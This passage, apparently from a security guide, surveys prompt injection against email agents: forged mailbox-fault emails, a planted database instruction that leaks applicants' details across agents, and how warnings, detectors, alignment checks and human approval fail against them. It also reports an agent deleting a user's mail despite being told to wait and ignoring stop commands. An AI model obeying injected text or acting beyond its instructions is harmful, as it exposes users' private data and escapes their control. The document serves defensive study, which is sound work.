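After the contest, the organisers replayed its attacks on models that the contestants had never faced. The attacks succeeded in 58 per cent of cases against GPT-4o, 47 per cent against GPT-5 mini and 22.8 per cent against GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting. They succeeded in 32 per cent of cases against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

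In earlier benchmarks, attacks succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against SecAlign, and no more than 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-5 in the benchmarks that test agents. But published defences that standard attacks rarely beat can still fail often in contests and other adaptive tests, where attackers know the defence and revise their messages.

The organisers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of techniques that contestants had used. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. Nobody refined these messages after a failure, so the 2 per cent success rate against GPT-5.2 is better evidence of how easily a machine can produce working attacks than of the limits of the model's resistance.

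All of this concerns one attack goal, getting the assistant to send an email that the user didn't ask for. The contest didn't test false summaries. These need no tool call, and none of the contest's success counts would have recorded them.

### The same defences against a forged fault

Wu and colleagues tried several text defences against their forged fault reports, repeating all 480 attempts for each one.

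| Defence | What it adds | Successful attacks out of 480 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 353 (73.54%) |
| Warning | A statement that email is untrusted | 348 (72.50%) |
| Sandwich | The user's instruction again, after the email | 342 (71.25%) |
| Delimiters | Markers around the email | 347 (72.29%) |
| Spotlighting | Labels showing that the text came from outside | 350 (72.92%) |
| Email-specific warning | A rule about claims that the mailbox is faulty | 291 (60.63%) |
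| Simple LLM detector | A model asked whether the email contains an injection | 341 (71.04%) |
| Detector for overridden instructions | A check for attempts to replace the user's instruction | 337 (70.21%) |
| Detector for mailbox claims | A check for unverified faults used to justify risky actions | 334 (69.58%) |

The four general prompt defences prevented between 3 and 11 of the 353 attacks that otherwise succeeded, which could easily be chance. The defences are prompts to distrust a stranger's instructions, but the forged fault relies on a false statement rather than an instruction.

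The email-specific warning lets the model read and summarise reports of full mailboxes or failed deliveries. But it tells the model not to send, delete or expose mail solely because an email says a repair requires it, unless a trusted tool or the user confirms the need. The warning prevented 62 attacks, far more than any other text defence in the test. The attack still succeeded in 43.75 per cent of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the six models, and in 72.50 per cent against DeepSeek-V3.2.

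The warning is also tailored to one kind of attack. Whoever writes the warning has to know in advance what false claim the sender will make, and a bill for teak oil or a supposed agreement with the owner would need different warnings.

The detectors' poor results are harder to interpret. The detector for mailbox claims only added a warning before emails it rated as high risk and left the rest unchanged, so its result mostly shows how little another warning helps. Blocking the flagged emails might have stopped more attacks but also withheld some genuine delivery failure notices, because a detector that is given only text can't check whether the mailbox is really full.

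This may partly explain why the LLM judge did so much better in Microsoft's contest, where a flagged attack counted as a failure whatever the assistant did next. Contestants also had to insert a request unrelated to the user's question, which gave the judge something to detect.

Ordinary mail filters may not catch the forged faults either. Wu and colleagues ran 120 of their messages through the four most downloaded spam and phishing classifiers on Hugging Face that read email text. Each flagged between 6 and 11 messages (5.00 to 9.17 per cent). Such classifiers look for signs like password requests and suspicious links, and a message that asks software to copy billing records may contain neither. Commercial services also use the sender's reputation, which this test left out, but the attack still reached agents through all ten email services the researchers tried.

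### How well the newest models resist

The models in those tests are now old. Developers have since trained new ones against large numbers of automated attacks and reported the results in system cards, the testing documents they publish with a model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives the most detailed figures for email. OpenAI tested Dots, its always-on personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra and read new mail without being asked. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, wrote emails meant to make the agents disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. It had information about which tools the agent had and when the agent was supposed to ask its user for confirmation.

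OpenAI ran one test a hundred times, and in each run the agent received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red repeatedly refined a single email using the agent's responses as feedback, while the agent started afresh each time. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded.

These are far better results than any in the older studies. They don't prove that the true rate is zero. When *n* independent attempts all fail, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible success rate (with 95 per cent confidence) at

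3 / *n*

For 2,638 attempts this is about 0.11 per cent. But the attempts came from only a hundred chains, each refining one email, and attempts within a chain resemble one another. If only the chains count as independent, up to 3 per cent of such chains might succeed.

GPT-Red was also part of the model's training, so the model had practised against this kind of attacker. A mailbox in which a third of the messages are attacks may make an agent more cautious, although the test with a fresh start each time avoids that problem. OpenAI describes the emails as having realistic sender identities but doesn't mention forged mailbox faults.

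People found more weaknesses than GPT-Red did. OpenAI's human testers got early versions of the agent to handle sensitive disclosures badly, and OpenAI changed its confirmation rules in response. Some known vulnerabilities remain. OpenAI says exploiting them usually takes a lot of preparation, and either advanced techniques or a user who has given the agent very broad permission. An owner who goes on holiday and tells her agent to do whatever each message asks has given it this kind of permission.

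The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks from its own contests, covering programming, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 27.0 per cent against that model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, had achieved the best result up to then on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

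Results for one kind of work may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface and had extra time to reason, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without additional safeguards. An owner should therefore look for a test on email, with tools like her own agent's.

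### What repetition does to a small risk

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. In the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, a 1 per cent chance per message (*p* = 0.01) and a hundred independent messages (*n* = 100) give

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so a defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks would probably fail against a sender who wrote a hundred times.

| Chance per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
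|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a defense makes an attack ten times less likely to work, the attacker has to send about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. This helps because many strange emails are much easier to notice than a few. It helps less if the attacker can spread them over many addresses and several months.

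Real attempts are seldom independent. Against Opus 4.6 with the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86 per cent after ten tries. The actual figure after 200 tries was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Apparently some attacks worked quickly while others hardly ever worked, however often the testers repeated them. In such cases, the formula that assumes independence exaggerates the danger.

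It can also understate the danger. Contestants in LLMail-Inject learned from each failure, so their later emails were more likely to succeed than their first. The owner can reduce the danger by blocking a sender after the first alarm, which ends the series of attempts early.

An attacker who doesn't care which firm he hits can ignore most of this. If he sends one message to each of *n* firms, he can expect *n* × *p* hijacks, whether or not the results are independent. If *p* is 1 per cent, ten thousand emails would hijack about a hundred agents, and each firm would have received only one email.

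### How much to rely on these defences

These defenses are worth using. Warnings and markers take almost no effort to add, and the better detectors forced contestants to make hundreds of attempts. Detectors also produce alarms, so the owner can learn of attempted attacks even when they fail. Judging by OpenAI's results, training has made the largest difference, and the owner benefits from it just by using a recent model.

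One could even argue that a model like GPT-6 Astra is now good enough to rely on. People also fall for fraudulent emails, and employers still hire clerks who might be deceived. If the agent is fooled less often than a clerk, replacing the clerk with the agent reduces the risk.

A clerk who is fooled usually makes one mistake at one firm, but thousands of firms may run the same model with much the same prompt. An email that works on one agent will probably work on many others, and the attacker can perfect it in private on their own agent. A clerk may also hesitate before sending a stranger the whole order sheet, while a hijacked agent can send it in seconds, even at night. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't justify giving an agent access it doesn't need.

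How much the owner can rely on these defences therefore depends on the harm a failure could cause. An agent that only labels mail can depend on a good model and a filter, because the worst result is a wrong label. The firm's invoice rule is nearly as safe if ordinary software fixes the recipient and a clerk compares each bill with the purchase records. The delivery agent can read every customer's order and write to anyone, so even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure per message is too high, because a single failure could expose every order.

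## Designs that limit what a message can cause

Developers can assume that some message will eventually fool the model, and build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm. Such designs don't have to recognise an attack, but they also restrict the agent's ordinary work. How much they restrict it depends largely on what the owner's rule leaves unspecified.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

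Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

A mailbox provides all three, and it stores the private data and the untrusted content together. One search can return a stranger's message alongside the owner's own correspondence.

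Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a limit for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers deleting mail or changing a setting. An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised.

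Meta describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that receives spam telling it to collect private mail and send it to the attacker. The attack works only if the bot reads mail from untrusted senders, has access to sensitive data, and can send mail to untrusted recipients without a person checking the draft. Removing any one of these three properties stops the attack. The furniture firm's rules differ in which of the three they need.

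| Rule | Strangers' text | Private data | Outward action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices to accounts | Yes | Only the invoice itself | Yes, to one address |
| Morning summary | Yes | Yes | None, if the display loads no images and the agent can't browse |
| Delivery answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a single agent carries out all three rules with one set of permissions, it has all three properties even while it forwards an invoice. The firm should therefore run each rule separately, with its own tools and a fresh context. The delivery rule would still need all three properties, because the agent has to read messages from strangers, look up answers in the order sheet and send them to customers. Meta acknowledges that background processes like this are hard to fit into its framework, because stopping for human review is disruptive.

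The framework also doesn't cover false statements in the agent's answer. The morning summary satisfies the Rule of Two but could still give the owner a wrong invoice amount.

### A reader without tools

In April 2023 Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which splits the agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the mail. Ordinary software passes material between them as named references, so the privileged model never sees the mail itself.

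Suppose the owner asks the agent to summarise the timber supplier's latest message and send the summary to accounts:

1. The privileged model requests the message. The software stores the text under a name such as EMAIL-1 and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of EMAIL-1. The software hands the text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as SUMMARY-1.
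3. The privileged model requests an email to accounts containing SUMMARY-1. The software inserts the actual words just before sending.

An instruction hidden in the supplier's message can manipulate the quarantined model, but that model has no tools to call. The instruction can still corrupt the summary, because the quarantined model writes it as free text.

A more serious weakness appears when the quarantined model's output determines where data goes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that other researchers found in his design. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but someone has planted text in the notes that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The agent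 then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

### A plan made before the mail is read

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In one of its six patterns, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, but it can change the text of the email.

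This suits standing rules well, because the owner writes the rule before the mail arrives. A developer can turn the invoice rule into a short program, check it once and run it on every message:

```
for each new message:
    label = reader(message)      (either "invoice" or "other")
    if label is "invoice":
        forward(message, accounts)
```

A model without tools reads the message. Ordinary software does everything else and stores the address of the accounts department. As in a Workspace Studio flow, a message can influence which branch the program takes but can't add a branch. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

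A request such as "deal with my mail while I'm away" can't become a program this way, because the right steps depend on what the messages say. The agent has to read the messages before it can plan, so the model that makes the plan has already read text that a stranger wrote.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft measured how often an agent can plan its tool calls before it reads any data (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). They call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. They counted 95 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office as data-independent, although half of these need a separate model to process text, for example to summarise it. The share is about 57 per cent in the banking and workplace chat environments. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so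 the right tool calls depend on the file.

Real mailboxes are probably harder than the office figure suggests, because few of AgentDojo's tasks require the agent to work out what to do from an email. The invoice rule technically depends on the data too, since the agent forwards only some messages. But each message needs only a yes or no, and the program already contains both outcomes.

### How much a label can carry

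If the software accepts only one of *k* labels from the reader, the message can influence everything that follows by at most

log₂ *k* bits

Suppose the firm replaces its separate conditions for incoming mail with one reader that gives each message one of four labels. Then *k* is 4, and each message can pass on at most 2 bits. Ordinary software determines what happens after each label.

| Label | What the software does | What happens if the label is wrong |
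|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Forwards the message to accounts | Accounts receives something that is not an invoice |
| Delivery question | Looks up the sender's own order and sends the date | The sender receives a date they didn't ask for |
| Complaint | Forwards the message to the owner | The owner reads something irrelevant |
| Other | Leaves the message in the inbox | A real invoice or complaint has to wait |

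A stranger who completely controls the reader can pick any row of this table. He can misroute his message, but he can't have it sent to a new recipient, because no label stands for a new address. If the reader could write the address itself, the stranger could name a mailbox of his own. A string of 30 characters, each chosen from 38 (letters, digits, the dot and the hyphen), can carry 30 × log₂ 38, or about 157 bits, which is more than enough for an address.

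A limit on the model's answers holds only if software enforces it, because an injection can override a prompt that asks for one of four words. The developer can instead restrict which tokens the model can output, or discard any answer that isn't one of the four. Costa and colleagues propose recording each answer's type along with its origin. A policy can then let a yes or no drawn from a stranger's email influence an action, but block free text from the same email.

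Even a short list of labels can allow a lot of harm if one of them triggers a dangerous action. If the firm added a label for "cancel the order", a single wrong answer could cancel a customer's order for a bench. The owner should therefore judge the list by the worst action on it rather than by its length.

The model that reads incoming mail should also process one message at a time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for invoices among many files and emails them to the accounting department. If a separate model examines each file and returns only yes or no, a malicious file can affect only the answer about itself. The attacker gains nothing more than he could by submitting a real invoice. If one model read ten messages together, a malicious message could cause it to mislabel the other nine.

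Reading one message at a time also prevents the reader from leaking secrets in the rest of the mailbox, because it sees only the attacker's own email. If it could see a six-digit login code elsewhere in the mailbox, an injection could make it signal the code through its labels. An attacker who can tell only whether a reply arrives learns at most one bit per message, so he would need about twenty messages to get the code.

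### When the message supplies the recipient or the task

A rule that sends complaints to "whoever should handle them" sets the steps of the plan but lets the reader fill in the recipient, as it did with Bob's address. The firm can fix this by limiting the reader's choice to its twelve employees. The choice then carries at most 3.6 bits of information, and a complaint may reach the wrong colleague but stays inside the firm.

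An agent told to "do what the message asks" has no fixed steps, because they depend on the message. With a list of permitted requests, such as changing a delivery date, the agent only has to label the message with one of them. The new date still has to come from the customer's message, but software can check that it is a working day in the next month much more easily than it can check whether a sentence is honest.

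Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to an email and calendar assistant. In their three sample requests, the user asks it to give the status of a project, tell regular collaborators about a holiday, and reply to an email with whatever information the sender requests, drawn from the user's recent mail. They think the choice and order of the assistant's actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text, so little would be lost by fixing the plan first.

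That seems right for the project summary. The holiday notice needs a plan that allows for an unknown number of recipients, and someone has to define "regular collaborators". If the software counts incoming messages, a stranger could qualify by writing every day. Counting only the people the user has written to would prevent this.

A fixed plan isn't enough to protect the third request, for which the assistant would read the email, search recent mail and reply to the sender. If the sender is the attacker, he can exploit those steps without changing the plan. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, his email could make the assistant look up additional private information and hide it in the reply, for example in invisible characters. Separating the reader from the planner doesn't solve this either, because the reader that drafts the reply receives both the attacker's text and the private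 mail.

The firm's delivery rule has the same form, so it has to limit what a reply can draw on. One of the other case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is a chatbot for a furniture retailer. They recommend preventing the model from reaching any other customer's data during a session, and removing the customer's words from the context before the model writes the answer. At the firm, this could work as follows:

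1. The reader takes the order number from the customer's email. Software rejects anything that doesn't have the form of an order number.
2. Software fetches that order only if the sender's authenticated address matches the one on the order.
3. A fresh model writes the answer from the order alone, without seeing the email, and software sends it to the address on the order.

If an attacker hijacked the model that reads the mail, it could supply a neighbour's order number, but the second step would reject it. The model that writes the answer never sees the attacker's text. The drawback is that if a customer asks the firm to copy in her husband, the system will ignore her request unless an employee picks it up.

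### CaMeL and the origin of each value

Fixed recipients and short lists don't suit an assistant that has to handle any request its user makes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system designed for that case. CaMeL keeps the separation between planner and reader and adds a record of where every value came from.

The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program. Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

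1. The program fetches the latest email. The interpreter marks it as a possible source of untrusted text.
2. A quarantined model extracts Bob's address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address, and marks it as derived from that email.
3. The program asks to send the reminder. The interpreter sees that the recipient came from an untrusted source, and checks whether it is an address the user already trusts. If it isn't, the user has to decide.

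An attacker can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but the interpreter will not send anything there without the user's approval. The interpreter's check does not depend on how persuasive the email is.

Willison also sees a privacy benefit. Reading is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the planning model then sees the user's request but not the mail.

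The main burden is writing and maintaining the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about designs that require ordinary users to think about such policies. Trusting everyone in the address book is a reasonable default for the furniture firm if its mail program doesn't automatically add everyone who writes in.

CaMeL has performed very well on security in AgentDojo but much less well on usefulness. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested the released CaMeL code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026), using GPT-4o-mini, also reports no successful attacks and a completion rate of 29.97 per cent, less than half that of an undefended agent. Both papers present rival designs and use versions of CaMeL adapted to their own test set-ups, so their results may understate its performance.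 *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in task completion from this family of defences at up to 30 per cent.

The planning model probably explains part of the difference. It has to write a correct program without seeing the data, which is hard for a small model like GPT-4o-mini. The design also works better when tasks are simple. The average CaMeL plan in AgentDojo has about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), while plans for an agent that operates a computer through its screen have about 41 calls and 40 branches. An email agent that uses the mail service's own tools is therefore much easier to protect in this way than one that clicks through a webmail page.

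*AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks to go beyond AgentDojo's fixed set and tested them against CaMeL and a related design, DRIFT, with several newer models. Attack success rates stayed in single digits.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It tested a "CaMeL-style" control on agents that run commands on a computer, and the control barely changed the attack success rate. The test doesn't count against CaMeL itself, because it reproduced only a gate that checked commands against a policy derived from the user's request. But a buyer should ask whether a product sold under the CaMeL name keeps outside text away from its planner.

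### FIDES and the people who may read each value

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. If one item has the permitted readers *S*₁ and another has *S*₂, a text that draws on both may go to the recipients *R* only if

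*R* ⊆ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂

so every recipient must be on both lists.

At the furniture firm, the owner, the accounts clerk and the customer may read an order, but only the owner and her solicitor may read the letters between them. An injection might make the agent add one of those letters to a reply about a delivery. Only the owner may read both the order and the letter, so the software would refuse to send the reply to the customer, without needing to detect the attack.

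The confidentiality policy limits where the data can go, but it doesn't prevent a hijack. For actions like deleting mail, FIDES can instead require that the decision and its details come only from trusted data. Using both policies gives the strongest protection.

FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planner may open a hidden text when it can't proceed otherwise. Opening the text marks the planner's whole context as untrusted, and the software then blocks consequential actions that require a trusted context. The planner can make smaller decisions without opening the text. Costa and colleagues describe a request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and, if there is one, create a calendar event. An isolated model reads the emails, and the planner sees only its yes or no answer. The isolated model then extracts the date, time and participants, which the software passes directly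 to the calendar.

The yes-or-no answer is tightly limited, but a stranger could still choose the time and the participants, so the calendar tool would need its own check on whom it may invite.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers rejected these on inspection. The kinds of case they excluded include attacks that only altered text, and FIDES treats answers to the user as inconsequential, so the result doesn't show whether FIDES prevents false summaries.

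On office tasks without an attack, the policies lower the completion rate much less when the agent also hides untrusted text from its planner.

| Agent | Without policies | With policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Agent whose planner never sees tool results | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| FIDES | 63.5% | 59.0% |

Once an ordinary agent reads a stranger's email, it becomes untrusted and can do little else. FIDES keeps most of its abilities because it can usually plan without reading the email. Averaged over the four AgentDojo environments, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies, and 16 per cent more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

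FIDES can still leak a small amount of information, because it controls the copying of data but not everything an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the firm's agent answers one email and ignores another, an outsider may be able to tell from the difference whether an order exists.

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, developed FIDES into Prudentia. It gives its planner the policies and labels, and requires the planner to justify opening a hidden text and list the actions it plans to take afterwards. This avoids needlessly tainting the context early. Prudentia completed up to 9 per cent more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help.

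It can also ask the user to endorse a whole message as trusted, so that a list of ten tasks from a colleague needs one approval instead of ten. Endorsing a stranger's email would be a mistake, because every sentence in it would then count as trusted.

### Text that becomes an instruction at the next agent

A system can lose these protections when one agent delegates work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. One agent read a database, another sent notifications by email or Slack, and a third directed both. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants.

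The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated it as data and did not change their plans. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated everything in the request as its user's instructions. The notification agent wrote a plan with an extra step and sent the applicants' details to the outside address as well as to Julie.

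Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Each agent followed its own plan, but the last agent had made its plan from instructions that included the stranger's text. Someone could use an invoice sent to the furniture firm's public address to give orders to the accounts agent in the same way.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data from outside. The receiving agent's planner receives the instruction "send this item to Julie" and the name of the item, but not its text. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran its own CaMeL, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL.

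The drop from 0.2 to 0.0 per cent may understate the improvement, because few of the benchmark's attacks got far enough to exploit the boundary, and an attacker who knew of the gap could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the less protected systems, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

### Checking the action and checking the claim

Developers can also leave an existing agent unchanged and check its actions before they take effect. Wu and colleagues tried three such checks, repeating all 480 attacks for each, in addition to the text defences that barely affected their forged fault reports.

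| Check | What it examines | Successful attacks out of 480 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 353 (73.54%) |
| AlignmentCheck | Whether the agent's visible reasoning and next action still serve the user's goal | 180 (37.50%) |
| Progent | Whether the user's task permits this tool with these details | 128 (26.67%) |
| EmailStateGuard | Whether the reported fault is real, and whether the action is a permitted and sensible response | 0 (0.00%) |

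AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source security software LlamaFirewall, uses one model to judge another's reasoning. A forged fault is designed to make the attacker's action look like part of the user's task. AlignmentCheck let through 28.75 per cent of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43.75 per cent of those on DeepSeek-V3.2.

Progent blocks tool calls that fall outside a policy for the current task. This is a firmer limit, but its effect depends on how tightly the policy fits the task. One of the four attack goals, showing the user a false text, needs no forbidden tool. Only 120 of the attempts had that goal, so at least eight of Progent's 128 failures must have involved creating or sending mail. Wu and colleagues explain that an action can be within the agent's permissions and look relevant to the task even though the reason for it is false.

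Test results differ on how much ordinary work Progent prevents. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, it completed 59 of 97 AgentDojo tasks, twice as many as CaMeL. In *INFUSE*, where agents ran commands on a computer, it cut the completion rate by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models measured. The AgentDojo result is more relevant to email agents because its tasks include mail.

EmailStateGuard, which Wu and colleagues wrote themselves, checks the claim on which their attack depends. Suppose a stranger's email says that the firm's mailbox is full and that the agent must send some old bills to a backup address:

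1. The agent accepts the claim and requests the tool that sends mail.
2. Before carrying out the request, EmailStateGuard logs in to the mail service and asks how much storage the mailbox is using. For other claims it can check whether the mailbox is available, compare message counts, or look for notices of failed delivery.
3. If the answer contradicts the email, it blocks the action.
4. If the mailbox really is full, it checks whether the user's task allows this tool, recipient and amount of mail, and whether the action makes sense as a repair. A full mailbox is no reason to send bills to an unknown address, so it still blocks the action.

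The storage figure comes from the mail service, and a stranger can't change it by writing a convincing email. Notices of failed delivery are weaker evidence because they arrive as messages, so an attacker could forge one to support their claim. The software would have to confirm that the mail service generated the notice.

EmailStateGuard stopped all 480 attacks, but Wu and colleagues designed it for exactly the attack they tested it on. The 480 attempts also used only 120 different messages. If only those count as independent, the rule of thumb for zero successes puts the highest plausible success rate for attacks of this kind at 3/120, or 2.5 per cent. The comparison also ranks the checks only by how many attacks they stopped, not by how much legitimate work they would block.

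Wu and colleagues did not try CaMeL or FIDES. Fixing the plan before the agent reads any mail should defeat most of their attack without checking the mailbox. If the owner asks only to hear her latest email, the plan contains no step that sends or drafts anything, and a forged fault can't add one. The forged fault could still make the model that reads the email present false text as the email.

EmailStateGuard also can't check claims that aren't about the mailbox. The bill for teak oil, for example, can be checked against the firm's purchase records but not against a mail server. Each kind of claim needs its own trustworthy record, and for some, such as a customer's statement that the owner agreed to a discount by telephone, the only record may be the owner's memory.

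## Approval, recipient limits and administrator controls

If the owner's memory is the only record of a discount, the software has to ask her before the agent confirms the discount to a customer. Only six of the 63 email agent applications that Wu and colleagues attacked required confirmation for sensitive operations.

Wu and colleagues count all 63 as hijacked in their data theft test but don't explain how they scored these six, so the result doesn't show how well confirmation protected them. Confirming each send does nothing to prevent false summaries.

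### What the owner needs to see

A forged fault report might lead the furniture firm's agent to request approval to email old bills to an outside address. If the approval box shows only a request to send an email, the owner can't judge whether it is safe. She needs to see the whole text, any attachments and the full address of every recipient, because a display name such as "Accounts" can be attached to any address. The program should also make invisible characters visible, since a hijacked model can use them to hide private data in an ordinary-looking reply.

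Seeing the incoming message that led to the request would also help her. Software can't tell which sentence influenced the model, but it can list the outside messages the model had read before making the request. A request to send out old bills looks much odder beside an unknown sender's email about a synchronisation fault.

Ordinary software should build the approval screen from the tool call, because the attacker's text could also influence a description written by the model. The software should then send exactly what the owner approved, and ask for approval again if anything changes.

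Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks such as sending mail and arranging meetings, shows the user a box that previews the draft email and labels medium and high risks, according to Microsoft's user instructions. The user can also open the technical details of the action. If Cowork proposes an Outlook mail rule, the box shows exactly what the rule will do, so the user could spot one that forwards her mail to a stranger. The instructions don't mention a preview of the incoming email that prompted the draft.

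Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork calls approval the product's "primary safety mechanism". In mid-2026 the card listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 among Cowork's models. Wu and colleagues found that forged fault reports fooled that model more than half the time. They didn't test Cowork, which has other safeguards, but the result suggests why Microsoft would want a person to check. Microsoft tested whether text could manipulate Cowork into emailing the wrong people or skipping approval, but the card gives no figures.

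### How volume weakens approval

Checking an email properly takes time, and the owner installed the agent to save time. Suppose the agent asks her to approve *n* emails a day, each takes *t* seconds to check, and she is willing to spend *T* seconds a day on checking. She checks as many as she has time for and approves the rest unread. If a proper check catches a share *c* of the harmful requests, then

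share caught = *c* × min(1, *T* / (*n* × *t*))

The table uses invented numbers: 30 seconds per check, five minutes a day, and a 90 per cent chance of catching a harmful request that she checks.

| Requests a day | Share she checks | Share of harmful requests she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 20 | 50% | 45% |
| 40 | 25% | 22.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 9% |

Checking all 40 would take her 20 minutes a day, or about 83 hours over 250 working days.

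The formula is crude. She may notice a strange recipient even when she skims, but after months of harmless requests she may check less carefully, which would lower *c* too. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often people approve harmful requests, and real figures could differ a lot from these.

Users can also skip these checks. In Cowork, "Approve All" accepts every pending request at once, and "Don't ask again" stops approval requests for similar actions. Microsoft limits "Don't ask again" to the current conversation and lists these permissions in a side panel. Copilot's connectors, which link it to other companies' services, are less strict. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) reports that connectors became able to create, change and delete content in December 2026. Copilot asks before each change by default, but a user can choose "Always allow"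 for a tool.

The firm would do better to send the owner fewer approval requests. A delivery answer doesn't need approval if software writes it as a fixed sentence and sends it only to the address on the order. The owner might then get three requests a day, all unusual, and have time to read them.

### When the model is merely told to wait

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an agent called OpenClaw on her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, but on her main inbox it began deleting mail without asking.

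Kamal Ahmed's Fortune column *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) quotes Yue's account that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it. TechBriefly reports a loss of more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent tried to delete mail.

Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and blamed context compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that a long session can fill the model's context window, and the software then compresses the contents so that the agent can continue. Yue's instruction to wait was apparently lost during compaction because her real inbox was much bigger than the test one. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the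 agent's files, though she thought she might have missed something.

These reports all rest on Yue's own account and none describes an attacker, but the agent's failure still matters for attacks. Her instruction was text in the model's context, and the software evidently didn't require her approval before deleting messages. Her commands to stop were also text, and the agent kept going. A trial on a small inbox could not reveal a fault that appears only when the context fills up.

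Two months later, Cowork had a quite different failure, which was irritating but left mail unsent. In *Cowork can't send emails?*, a post on Microsoft's forum, VirginiaH1 (2026) complained that Cowork kept asking for approval but the approval box never appeared. Cowork could email the user, but messages to anyone else did not go out. The cause is uncertain because the explanation in the post came from Cowork.

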